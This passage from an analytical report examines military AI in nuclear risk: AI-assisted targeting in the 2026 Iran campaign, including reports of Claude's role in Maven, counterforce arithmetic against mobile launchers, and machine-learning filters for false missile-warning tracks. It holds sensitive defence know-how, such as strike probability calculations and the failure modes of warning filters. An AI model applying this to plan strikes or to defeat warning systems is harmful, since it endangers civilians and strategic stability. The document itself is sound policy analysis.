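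Reports conflict about the role of Anthropic's Claude, the language model involved. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Either account could be true of the wider campaign, but neither explains how the school got onto the target list, which had included it as a military site for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

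Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human mistakes. But Bloomberg's sources later said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets.

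The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays another account, from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officials ignored them for the sake of speed. The two accounts may concern different software, and both could be partly right. An automatic check could have saved the school if nothing warned the staff, but officials who had already dismissed warnings might have dismissed that one too. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the pace left less time to finalise them.

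The Minab strike was a conventional attack on a fixed building, and a person, not a model, seems to have made the original error. But it is an example of a wrong entry that stayed in a target database for years and then passed every later check, all of them rushed. A better detector wouldn't have helped, because there was a building at those coordinates.

Three years earlier, McDonnell and colleagues had listed a more relevant use of AI: software that monitors known targets and removes them from the target list as they fall into disuse. Detecting a wall that had been visible from space for about a decade wouldn't have required exceptional accuracy. The software would, however, have had to be connected to the target list, which the analyst's 2019 note was not.

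## Could better target-finding make nuclear war more likely?

A target-finding program can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it makes no mistakes. If it works well, or seems to, another country may fear losing its nuclear weapons before it can use them.

The fear is that better target-finding could weaken a state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To retaliate, a state needs some of its weapons to survive, an order to reach their crews, and the warheads to get through any defences. Counterforce strikes threaten this ability by targeting the weapons and usually the command posts that would give the order.

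The argument that AI makes this worse has four premises:

1. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive one to retaliate.
2. AI may help an adversary find and destroy weapons that depend on hiding.
3. A state that fears this will disperse its weapons, let more people order their use, or plan to launch sooner.
4. Those reactions make a crisis more dangerous.

Better target-finding could lead a state to launch early even if AI played no part in the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, partly because states have no agreed definitions of it. Even if every state followed the principle perfectly, it would be insufficient here, because a human would be the one deciding to launch early.

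### Why finding most of the launchers isn't enough

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 5 would survive. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 50 |
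|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Even at 99 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one launcher survives. How much that matters depends on how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school of thought that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

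Destroying a launcher requires finding it, tracking it until a weapon arrives, and hitting it. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, the chance of destroying a launcher would be 73 percent, and 13 or 14 launchers would survive. AI mainly helps with finding and tracking.

Mobile launchers are hard to destroy even after they have been found, and even with nuclear weapons. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on a model built at RAND, an American research organisation, that allows for a launcher driving away while the missile is in the air. With a ten-minute flight, it takes three of the larger American submarine warheads (475 kilotons each) or five of the smaller ones (100 kilotons each) to cover one launcher. Fifty launchers would therefore take 150 or 250 warheads, and each false entry on the target list would use up as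 many warheads as a real launcher. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy each launcher with one or two nuclear warheads, but the attacker would first have to move forces close to the adversary's territory, which the adversary would probably notice.

The table also assumes independent failures, which are unlikely if a single model does all the searching. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the software copes with the adversary's wartime camouflage, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with 99 percent probability. In the other 20 percent of cases it copes badly, and the figure is 54 percent. The average is still 90 percent, and an average of 5 launchers still survive. But the chance of destroying all 50 has risen from 0.5 percent to 48 percent, and if the software copes badly, about 23 survive. (These figures are invented.)

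Correlated failures therefore make a first strike look much more likely to succeed, but they also make the consequences of failure much worse for the attacker. The attacker could not tell from a peacetime record which outcome to expect, because the adversary could save its best camouflage for a war. The defender can have correlated failures too, for instance if 20 launchers share one tunnel or all 50 wait for orders over the same radio link.

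Missile defence also raises the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation. Suppose that each launcher again has an independent 90 percent chance of being destroyed, that each survivor fires one warhead, and that a missile shield stops 80 percent of warheads. Each launcher then has only a 2 percent chance of landing a warhead on the attacker, and the chance that none of the 50 does so is 36 percent. A shield that would be hopeless against a full attack could therefore be quite useful against the few warheads left after a first strike.

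Russia and China made a similar point in a joint statement of May 2025, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They said that the American Golden Dome plan rejects the "inseparable interrelationship" between strategic offensive and defensive arms and encourages the development of ways to destroy missiles before launch. That passage is about missile defence and doesn't mention AI. Elsewhere in the statement, according to Interfax (2025), the two countries call for further cooperation on the military use of AI.

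### Is hiding getting harder?

Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that it could, in *The New Era of Counterforce*. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center policy brief on the article, lists three ways to protect nuclear weapons: hardening them (for example, in concrete silos), concealing them, and having a lot of them. They argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening, better sensors are undermining concealment, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced the number of weapons.

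Their firmest figures concern hardening. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. They write that plausible strikes could now eliminate even 200 silos. At 90 percent per warhead, firing three at each silo, or 600 in total, would give about an 82 percent chance of destroying all 200, if the warheads' failures were unrelated. The strike would destroy the missiles only if they were still in their silos when the warheads arrived.

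Accuracy of this kind owes little to AI, but it makes mobile missiles and submarines more important to a state that wants to be sure it can retaliate. Lieber and Press are more cautious about these forces, saying that finding mobile ones "remains a major challenge". They describe a trend based on more varied sensors and faster processing, but don't give a success rate. They also point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. It did so without modern AI, which shows that a skilled navy can track noisy submarines at sea.

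Lieber and Press's argument doesn't show that American submarines are now in danger. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a published exchange with them, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that the pair gave no technically valid basis for extending their claim to the American submarine force. This gap is serious because a country with even a few undetected submarines can still retaliate even if its silos are destroyed.

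Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, expects the gap to close eventually. She was the chief American negotiator of the New START arms treaty and later NATO's deputy secretary general. She argues that networks of sensors, with AI to analyse their data, will expose hidden forces within 20 or 25 years. She expects all five official nuclear powers to lose their concealment at about the same time because they are competing for the same technology. She had long doubted that anyone could make the sea transparent, but quantum sensors, which may detect much fainter signals than existing ones, made her wonder. Her view is a reason to keep watching the technology, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast based on measured detection ranges.

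Gottemoeller herself doubts that exposing an enemy's nuclear forces would make a disarming strike practical. Hitting a large mobile force in real time would be extremely difficult, and she calls it "far-fetched" to expect scattered ships, aircraft and missiles to fire with perfect timing while the defender disrupts their communications. The defender can also use new technology to improve its decoys and concealment.

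At one of RAND's workshops in 2017, a group made up mainly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track and target an adversary's retaliatory forces. A second group disagreed. It included AI researchers, one of whom specialised in generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes good enough to fool another. This group thought that most machine-learning systems are inherently vulnerable to being fooled in this way, so a state could use such attacks to hide its launchers. Geist and Lohn add that the attacks can work even without access to the adversary's model. But most of the demonstrations they had in mind involved changing the pixels of a picture. A state hiding a launcher would instead have to change how a 20-metre lorry looks to radar and cameras from every angle, and it couldn't easily find out whether it had succeeded.

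Cost also seems to favour the side hiding its weapons. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, increasing the number of launchers from 50 to 100 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 60 to 37 percent. *Variable MADness* cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's view that, between capable superpowers, modest spending on retaliatory forces readily offsets very large spending on offence. Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025), whose title refers to mutual assured destruction, introduces a set of journal articles on whether machine learning, small satellites and other technologies will change this. He says the articles suggest that the United States' chances of destroying enough of a major rival's weapons to limit the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining".

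The danger to smaller arsenals is more plausible. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) concludes that large and varied arsenals will probably stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a sudden technological lead could also upset the balance, but Gottemoeller expects rivals to stay roughly level.

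Even if they did stay level, the result might not be stable. Gottemoeller suggests that equal vulnerability could be stabilising. It could be if each side can destroy the other's cities but not its weapons, because then neither gains by firing first. But if each can destroy the other's weapons, the side that fires first gains a great deal.

### A capability nobody can check

Geist and Lohn argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. A tracking system that nearly works might even be more dangerous than one that works, because it adds to uncertainty.

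Satellites can count an adversary's silos and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but neither can measure how well a program finds launchers. The program's accuracy depends on its model, training data and sensors, and an update could change that accuracy overnight. Its owner has little reason to disclose how well it works. If the program works, revealing how would help the adversary hide its launchers, and if it doesn't, admitting that would give up a useful threat. Rivals can therefore learn little from the owner's silence about whether the program works.

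Capability and belief can come apart in either direction:

| | Adversary thinks its launchers are safe | Adversary thinks its launchers are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **The program doesn't work** | Little changes | The adversary takes dangerous precautions for no reason |
| **The program works** | No precautions, but a first strike might succeed | Dangerous precautions, with some justification |

Two of the four outcomes involve dangerous precautions, and one of those could occur without working AI. Poor results in public tests are therefore only partly reassuring, because foreign planners may assume that the secret systems are much better.

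Russian planners can point to an American research project from the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn write that both Russia and China appear to believe the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces, and that Russian analysts have debated their country's vulnerability at length in the military press. Even if the United States doesn't intend to threaten Russia or China, they add, it wants to be able to find the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, and both countries fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to their own launchers.

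Countries can also misjudge their own AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a framework in which the risks countries will take with AI in the nuclear domain depend on how their beliefs about technical progress compare with actual progress. A leader who overestimates a tracking program might make threats that the program couldn't support. Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely.

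### What a frightened state might do

Dispersing launchers is the mildest reaction. Launchers that leave their garrison are harder to destroy, but an adversary may read the movement as preparation for an attack. Dispersal also puts nuclear weapons on public roads, where crews have more trouble guarding them and staying in touch with headquarters.

Delegating launch authority makes it possible to retaliate even if a strike kills the leaders who would give the order. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would fire its surviving missiles automatically if it couldn't reach the political leadership. It seems to have chosen Perimetr instead, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field but still require a human to act. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders wanted Perimetr because they feared a strike on themselves. Delegation makes retaliation more certain,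 but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

Earlier launch means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, instead of waiting to see what survives. Around 2000, Russia thought it could rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn believe that fears about the mobile missiles' vulnerability helped change this policy. Russia invested in the Sarmat, a large new silo-based missile. It would probably have to launch during an attack or depend on active defences to survive.

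A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a leader sees signs of an attack and has to choose between launching now and waiting. Launching makes sense, on this crude view, when:

*chance the attack is real × harm from waiting > chance it isn't × harm from launching by mistake*

Suppose launching by mistake would do 100 units of harm. If most of the leader's weapons would survive an attack, waiting during a real attack might do 5 units, and the leader should launch only if at least 95 percent sure that the attack is real. If almost none would survive, waiting might do 50 units, and the threshold falls to 67 percent. The numbers are made up, and no leader would calculate this precisely, but a state does need less evidence to use its weapons when it is more afraid of losing them, so the same false alarm becomes more dangerous even if the warning system hasn't changed.

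The pressure to strike early could be greatest on states with small arsenals. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, describes the worry that such states have reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose the ability to.

States can instead build more launchers, better decoys or quieter submarines, which is expensive but doesn't shorten anyone's time to decide. SIPRI thinks China's build-up probably reflects, in part, concern that advanced American conventional weapons threaten its deterrent. A more unusual response is Status-6, also known as Poseidon, an enormous nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed to cross an ocean autonomously and destroy coastal cities. Geist and Lohn think the Russians probably saw it as a last resort for retaliation, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

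The claim that exposed forces make a crisis more dangerous is convincing for a state that is poor, short of time or already at war, because such a state may have no slower way to protect itself. The claim is much weaker for a rich state with decades to adapt.

### Conventional weapons and the war with Iran

Conventional forces could also use software that finds nuclear missile launchers. SIPRI is especially concerned that greater autonomy could make conventional systems, such as precision missiles and AI-assisted surveillance, better at finding and destroying nuclear forces. A state might also be more willing to use these systems than nuclear weapons. Geist and Lohn similarly argue that a leader can threaten a conventional strike on missile launchers far more believably than a nuclear one.

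Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either type of warhead, and American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An attacker trying to destroy only conventional missiles could hit nuclear ones by mistake, or blind a satellite its opponent needs for nuclear warning.

SIPRI reports that Ukrainian forces used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. It also reports that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine put more emphasis on air and space attacks, including drone attacks, as possible grounds for nuclear use. Russia did not respond to the attacks with nuclear weapons, so losing part of a nuclear force to conventional attack need not lead to nuclear escalation. But bombers parked on an airfield are among the easiest nuclear forces to find, and Russia still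 had its missiles and submarines.

The 2026 war with Iran has made this debate more pressing. The New Republic argues that the AI behind the campaign is now coming to the American nuclear arsenal and could encourage pre-emptive strikes on an adversary's missiles. It cites job advertisements for AI engineers at or near US Strategic Command as evidence of AI's growing role, but these don't show a plan to attack anyone's launchers. It also reports that Rhombus Power, a company that tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. We don't know how difficult those predictions were, so the accuracy rate is weak evidence of how well AI can find missiles.

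CSIS estimates that Maven helped American forces strike ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign as they could have before Maven. According to a White House count reported by Klare, they hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites security experts who think AI-assisted analysis may have made mobile launchers significantly more vulnerable than Iraq's were in 1991.

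None of these figures is a success rate against mobile launchers, though, and a strike on nuclear missiles would differ from the air campaign against Iran in two ways. Aircraft can return the next day for targets they missed, but a disarming nuclear strike has to succeed before the enemy fires its surviving missiles. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so each launcher that escaped could do only conventional damage. Even the conventional results were incomplete. In the Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war*, a writer on Israeli security says the United States and Israel were surprised by how quickly Iran had replenished its missiles.

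The attack on Iran's leaders may be more relevant. The New Republic reports that the bombing killed the supreme leader, much of the security cabinet and much of the command of the Revolutionary Guards. A nuclear-armed government would have good reason to worry that its own leaders could be killed before they could order a launch, and the obvious protection is to delegate launch authority. Better surveillance of people could therefore make nuclear command more dangerous even if the missiles stayed hidden.

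### Limits that an adversary could verify

Lieber and Press think the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal, a conclusion many arms controllers would reject. They argue that the technology will advance anyway and could deter enemies or limit damage in a war. They accept that this policy may set off arms races and lead rivals to deploy their weapons in dangerous ways. Their case against restraint is weaker if Glaser is right that major rivals can cheaply stay ahead, since the United States would then provoke those reactions without gaining the ability to disarm them.

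Gottemoeller proposes that nuclear states agree not to target one another's second-strike forces, and support the agreement by exchanging information and improving communication between leaders. On its own, such a promise would be almost impossible to verify, because a target list is data on a secret computer.

Geist and Lohn suggest limiting the weapons instead. States could agree not to base or deploy the weapons most useful for a disarming strike within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers. Ships, aircraft and missile batteries are much easier to observe than software, and keeping them further away gives launchers more time to move. But the cruise missiles that could be used in such a strike also have conventional uses, and a military would have to give up some of those.

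## Can AI reduce false alarms in missile warning?

AI can probably reduce the number of harmless heat sources that warning crews have to examine, but there is no public evidence that it reduces false attack warnings that reach leaders. False alarms are most dangerous in a country that fears losing its nuclear weapons.

American crews sort through thousands of suspicious signals a month and dismiss almost all of them. Serious false alarms have been much rarer. The American ones of 1979 and 1980 came from an exercise scenario and a faulty computer chip, so no filter for infrared signals would have stopped them.

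### How heat and echoes become tracks

A track is a record of one moving object, built from repeated sightings. The main American warning satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. They carry scanning and staring sensors, according to Lockheed Martin's *Space-Based Missile Warning, Tracking & Defense*. A scanning sensor sweeps across a wide area, while a staring sensor watches one area continuously.

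Software compares each new image with the expected background and marks any pixel that is too bright. It then tries to link marks from successive images into a path that a single object could have followed. If the path lasts long enough, the software estimates the object's speed, heading and altitude and compares them with those of known missiles. One satellite can measure the direction of the heat source but not its distance, so the altitude is uncertain until a second satellite detects the object or the path clearly matches a known type of missile.

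Ground radars transmit their own signal and can follow the missile after its engines burn out. The delay before an echo returns gives the object's distance, and the change in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. The Space Force accepted a new radar of this kind in Alaska in December 2025, according to its Combat Forces Command.

Radars also pick up satellites, debris and the northern lights. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland detected echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite would be unlikely to make the same mistake, because the Moon's infrared signal differs from that of a rocket engine.

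### Why better sensors produce more false tracks

Infrared sensors detect many sources of heat besides missiles. The Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States began launching in 1970, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026.

Random noise also causes false detections. Suppose a sensor has a million pixels, and the software marks any pixel that rises five standard deviations above its normal level (a standard deviation measures how much the pixel usually flickers). Noise alone would cause about one false mark every three or four images. Engineers could lower the threshold to four standard deviations to detect missiles that are 20 percent fainter, but noise would then cause about 32 false marks in every image, over 100 times as many.

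Most of these marks would never become tracks, because random flickers rarely line up along a plausible path. A less noisy sensor would also let engineers detect fainter missiles with fewer false marks. But it would pick up more real heat from small fires, gas flares, aircraft engines and sunlight on clouds. Some of these sources stay visible across many images and appear to move, so they are much harder to reject than noise.

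John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET, "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get." Raising the detection threshold would reduce false tracks, but it would also miss the fainter missiles that the better sensor was meant to find.

### The False Track Reduction project

Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning is a filter that sorts tracks after older software has formed them. The idea came from Anita McCorvey and her team at Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force. The project won $3 million in the command's first "Fight Tonight" competition in 2022. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), the most detailed public account of the project, puts its total budget at $5.4 million.

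Crews were examining more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The team expected both real and false tracks to increase as the military added satellites and conflicts continued. Its algorithms assess dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classify it as real or false in real time. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, the team found it could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real events. Reim specifies in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the 80 percent figure applies to SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above roughly the same part of the Earth.

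If the monthly total and the false-alarm ratio describe the same set of tracks, the filter would change a crew's work as follows.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real events a month | About 5 | About 5 |
| False tracks a month | About 6,495 | About 1,300 |
| False tracks for each real event | 1,200 | 240 |
| Average time between tracks | 7 minutes | 33 minutes |

This would save a lot of work, though 99.6 percent of the remaining tracks would still be false. The benefit would be greater than average during a war, when tracks may arrive in bursts and crews have the least time to examine each one.

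Five real events a month seems too low. There were more than 200 orbital launch attempts in 2023, at least 17 a month, and Russia was also firing missiles at Ukraine. Either the announcement uses "real event" in a narrower sense, or the monthly total and the ratio come from different counts. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how much the filter could help, but not a reliable count of launches.

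### What zero misses can prove

Removing 80 percent of the false tracks is impressive only if the filter also keeps the real ones. A filter can be highly accurate without doing so. At the announced ratio, a program that labelled every track false would miss every missile and still be right 99.9 percent of the time.

The proof of concept had no misses, but how much that shows depends on the number of real tracks in it. If the filter's true miss rate is *p*, and misses are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* real tracks is:

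*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that the test could not rule out with 95 percent confidence, which is about 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large.

Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks were real. If the test had the same mix as normal operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones, roughly 15 months' worth. The team may well have added more real tracks from older records.

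| Real tracks in the test | Highest miss rate not ruled out | At about 5 real events a month |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% | One miss every 5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | One miss every 5 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | One miss every 50 years |

These are upper limits, and the true miss rate could be far lower. But they hold only if the team tested the filter on tracks not used to build or adjust it. If engineers adjusted the threshold until the filter kept every real track in the study, zero misses would reveal little about the next launch. The real tracks also need to be varied, because fifty tests of the same missile from the same site provide much less evidence than fifty different launches.

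A low random miss rate would hardly matter in a large attack. If the filter missed 3.6 percent of 100 missiles, about 96 would still appear on the screen. The filter would be more likely to miss an entire attack if it involved only one missile, or a new type of missile that the filter consistently classified as harmless.

### Hiding a track or labelling it

A lost track matters less if an operator can still see it, but public accounts conflict on whether that would be possible. Sodders says the goal is to reduce the false events "presented to operators". McCorvey says that eliminating false tracks is essential in a conflict and that she wants operators to have to make only the final decision. But Stengel told C4ISRNET that when something didn't seem like a real missile, the system would still show it to the operator to decide.

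If the filter hides tracks, the crew's list shrinks by 80 percent, but nobody will notice when it hides a missile. If it only labels them, all 6,500 tracks remain on the list, and the filter saves time only if crews spend less of it on tracks labelled "probably false". Even at the worst miss rate in the table, only about one in 27,000 of those tracks would be real. A crew member could work for years without seeing a wrong label, and might reasonably stop checking them.

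As a compromise, the software could move doubtful tracks to a second list and bring one back if a radar or another satellite detected something in the same place. Engineers could also compare the doubtful tracks with known space launches and missile tests every month. Such launches usually leave other evidence, so engineers could find any that the filter had wrongly marked as doubtful without rechecking 5,000 tracks by hand.

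### The filter and FORGE

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by March 2025 but does not appear to have announced that it did. The filter may be in service, delayed or cancelled.

Meanwhile, the ground system around it has been changing. The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) receives and processes data from warning satellites and passes the results to crews. It also includes the ground stations and the software for controlling the satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's new processing software on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. Neither that command's account nor Space Systems Command's mentions False Track Reduction.

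It is unclear how the projects are related. Northrop Grumman intended its filter for SBIRS, and Sodders reported that it would be added to the existing system without disrupting the older algorithms. FORGE is replacing that system, and a different company, SciTec, wrote FORGE's processing software. The Space Force could have moved the filter into FORGE, or SciTec could have written software that does the same job.

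SciTec (2025) claims that its software uses "AI/ML throughout the stack", and that this dramatically increases the system's sensitivity and helps it detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". The company gives no error rates and doesn't explain which steps use machine learning. If the claim is accurate, American missile warning now uses machine learning, which the 2022 CNA study could not establish. The Space Force would also be using AI both to filter out false tracks and to detect fainter objects, which tends to produce more false tracks.

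FORGE has not yet taken over the most important mission. The 11th Space Warning Squadron mainly follows regional missile launches and gathers technical intelligence on them. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron carries out what the Space Force calls its "no-fail mission", which FORGE should begin to support by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. This may explain why Mishra and Reiner still described early-warning software as rule-based in the same month that the 11th Squadron accepted FORGE.

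Starting with regional launches is sensible, because the software can be tested on the many real missiles that Russia, Iran and others have launched. An earlier trial of FORGE's basic framework also used real events. According to an account carried by GPS World, the framework performed "in family with the legacy system", which suggests that it did about as well as the old system. That trial predated SciTec's processing software, so it provides little evidence of how well the AI works.

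### Learning from tests and space launches

There is no nuclear missile attack on record, so engineers have to train warning software on missile tests, space launches and, more recently, conventional missiles fired in war. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest adding simulated data for newer or less-tested missiles, based on physical models of how their rockets burn.

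Simulation is most reliable for things that physics determines, such as the heat of an engine burning a known fuel, and much less reliable for an enemy's choices. A missile test usually involves one missile on a familiar route, often with advance notice to keep aircraft and ships away. An attack could involve hundreds of missiles launched from silos, road vehicles and submarines, with decoys and jamming. An engineer can simulate such an attack, but a model trained on the simulation will learn the engineer's assumptions about what an attack looks like.

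Hypersonic weapons are a particular concern because some glide and manoeuvre instead of following a predictable arc. Sodders' article on FORGE describes them as dimmer and very hard to track. A filter trained mainly on older missiles might classify a faint object that changes direction as a false track. Stengel accepts that engineers will have to add new weapons to the training data as countries develop them. Engineers can do this only after someone has observed the weapon or accurately guessed its behaviour.

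The satellites are changing as well. The first of two new geosynchronous warning satellites was due to launch no earlier than October 2026, according to GAO. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reports that FORGE has begun taking in data from a satellite with a wide field of view. In April 2026 Kratos, another defence company, won a $446.8 million agreement to supply ground equipment for warning satellites in medium orbits, and the equipment will connect to FORGE, according to *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied* (Taylor, 2026).

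Each new sensor will record fires, clouds and missiles slightly differently, so a filter trained on SBIRS data will need retraining and new tests. At five real events a month, a new satellite would take about 17 years to record 1,000 real events. Engineers could convert old SBIRS recordings into what the new sensor would probably have recorded, but the test would depend on the accuracy of the conversion.

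Handwritten rules are not clearly safer than machine learning. Hruby and Miller point out that a rule-based system also fails under conditions for which nobody wrote a rule, and that machine learning typically covers many more conditions if it has enough data. They also cite experts who expected nuclear systems to use rule-based AI because the consequences of failure are so severe. One advantage of handwritten rules is that engineers can inspect them for gaps before an attack.

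### When the sensor is at fault

Sometimes the sensor causes a false track. A damaged pixel that always reads hot will seem to move across the ground as a scanning sensor sweeps. A clock error could make one missile look like two because the satellites would place it in different positions at the same moment.

Anomaly detection suits this job because a working sensor produces enormous amounts of normal data. Software can compare each pixel with its own history, check whether known stars appear in the right places, and compare readings from two satellites watching the same area. If only one satellite detects a heat source that both should detect, the software can warn the crew before anyone treats the source as a missile.

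This kind of monitoring will be most needed on new satellites, which will have the least operating history to support it. The Space Development Agency wants 154 satellites in its low-orbit network for missile tracking and military communications, and 42 were in orbit by early 2026. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, quotes an internal document that gives a "high probability" of finding mission-critical defects only after launch. GAO separately reviewed the low-orbit network and found that the Pentagon was overestimating the readiness of some critical parts. GAO also reports that tests of the sensor software for the first of the larger geosynchronous satellites found so many anomalies that the contractor began testing around the clock.

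Anomaly-detection software may treat a defect as normal if the satellite has had it from the beginning and there is no record of how a healthy satellite of the same type behaves. Comparing the satellite with an older one would help, if any are still working.

Software that checks for sensor faults could also mistake a real attack for one. A nuclear attack would produce the most abnormal data a warning satellite had ever sent. If dozens of very bright sources appeared within a minute, software trained on data from normal days might classify them as a sensor fault. It should therefore flag suspicious data rather than remove them. Hruby and Miller note that there are, fortunately, few data on early-warning failures, which makes it hard to test whether software can tell a broken sensor from a real attack.

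### Combining sensors without losing a check

A second sensor can do far more than a filter to separate real missiles from false tracks. Suppose a crew has 240 false infrared tracks for every real one. A radar then looks for each object and detects 95 percent of the real missiles, but returns a matching echo for only 1 in 1,000 of the false tracks. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the missile flies through the radar's view.)

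The odds that a confirmed track is real are:

*(1 ÷ 240) × (0.95 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 4 to 1*

So an echo raises the chance that the track is real from 0.4 percent to about 80 percent. Without an echo, the chance would fall to about 1 in 4,800.

Data fusion can make this comparison automatically. NORAD already uses Pathfinder to fuse data from many sensors, and FORGE should eventually take in data from ground radar as well as satellites. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who manages the programme, gives the example of matching a hit from SBIRS with information from ground radar.

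In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit requests proposals, due by 24 September 2026, for software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software must display results within 5 seconds of receiving data, preferably within 2, and handle bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes a minute. It must also produce alerts with confidence scores, both for people and for "automated workflows". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it mainly as a missile-defence project. The request does not connect the software to nuclear launch orders.

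Fusion can make a second sensor less useful as a check on the first. In a technique called cueing, software directs the radar to the place where the satellite detected something and lowers the radar's threshold there so that it can detect a fainter echo. This helps find real missiles, but it also makes the radar more likely to match noise or debris to the satellite's detection. If the share of false tracks that get a matching echo rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the chance that a confirmed track is real falls from 80 to about 17 percent, although the screen would show "confirmed by radar" in both cases.

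The two sensors can also develop the same weakness. If one program processes both sets of data, one bad update could make both show a missile that isn't there. If an engineer trained the radar's model on examples labelled by the infrared system, the model would learn the infrared system's mistakes. Before fusion, keeping the data in separate systems slowed everyone down but stopped some of these errors from spreading.

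Including intelligence reports in the fused score can lead leaders to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent before anyone considers the new evidence, and that sensor data and a separate intelligence report each multiply the odds of an attack by ten. The fused score would correctly be about 50 percent. But a leader who has already read the report and doesn't know that the score includes it may count it again and arrive at 91 percent. An adversary's exercise that alarmed analysts a week earlier could thus make an ambiguous heat signal look much more like an attack.

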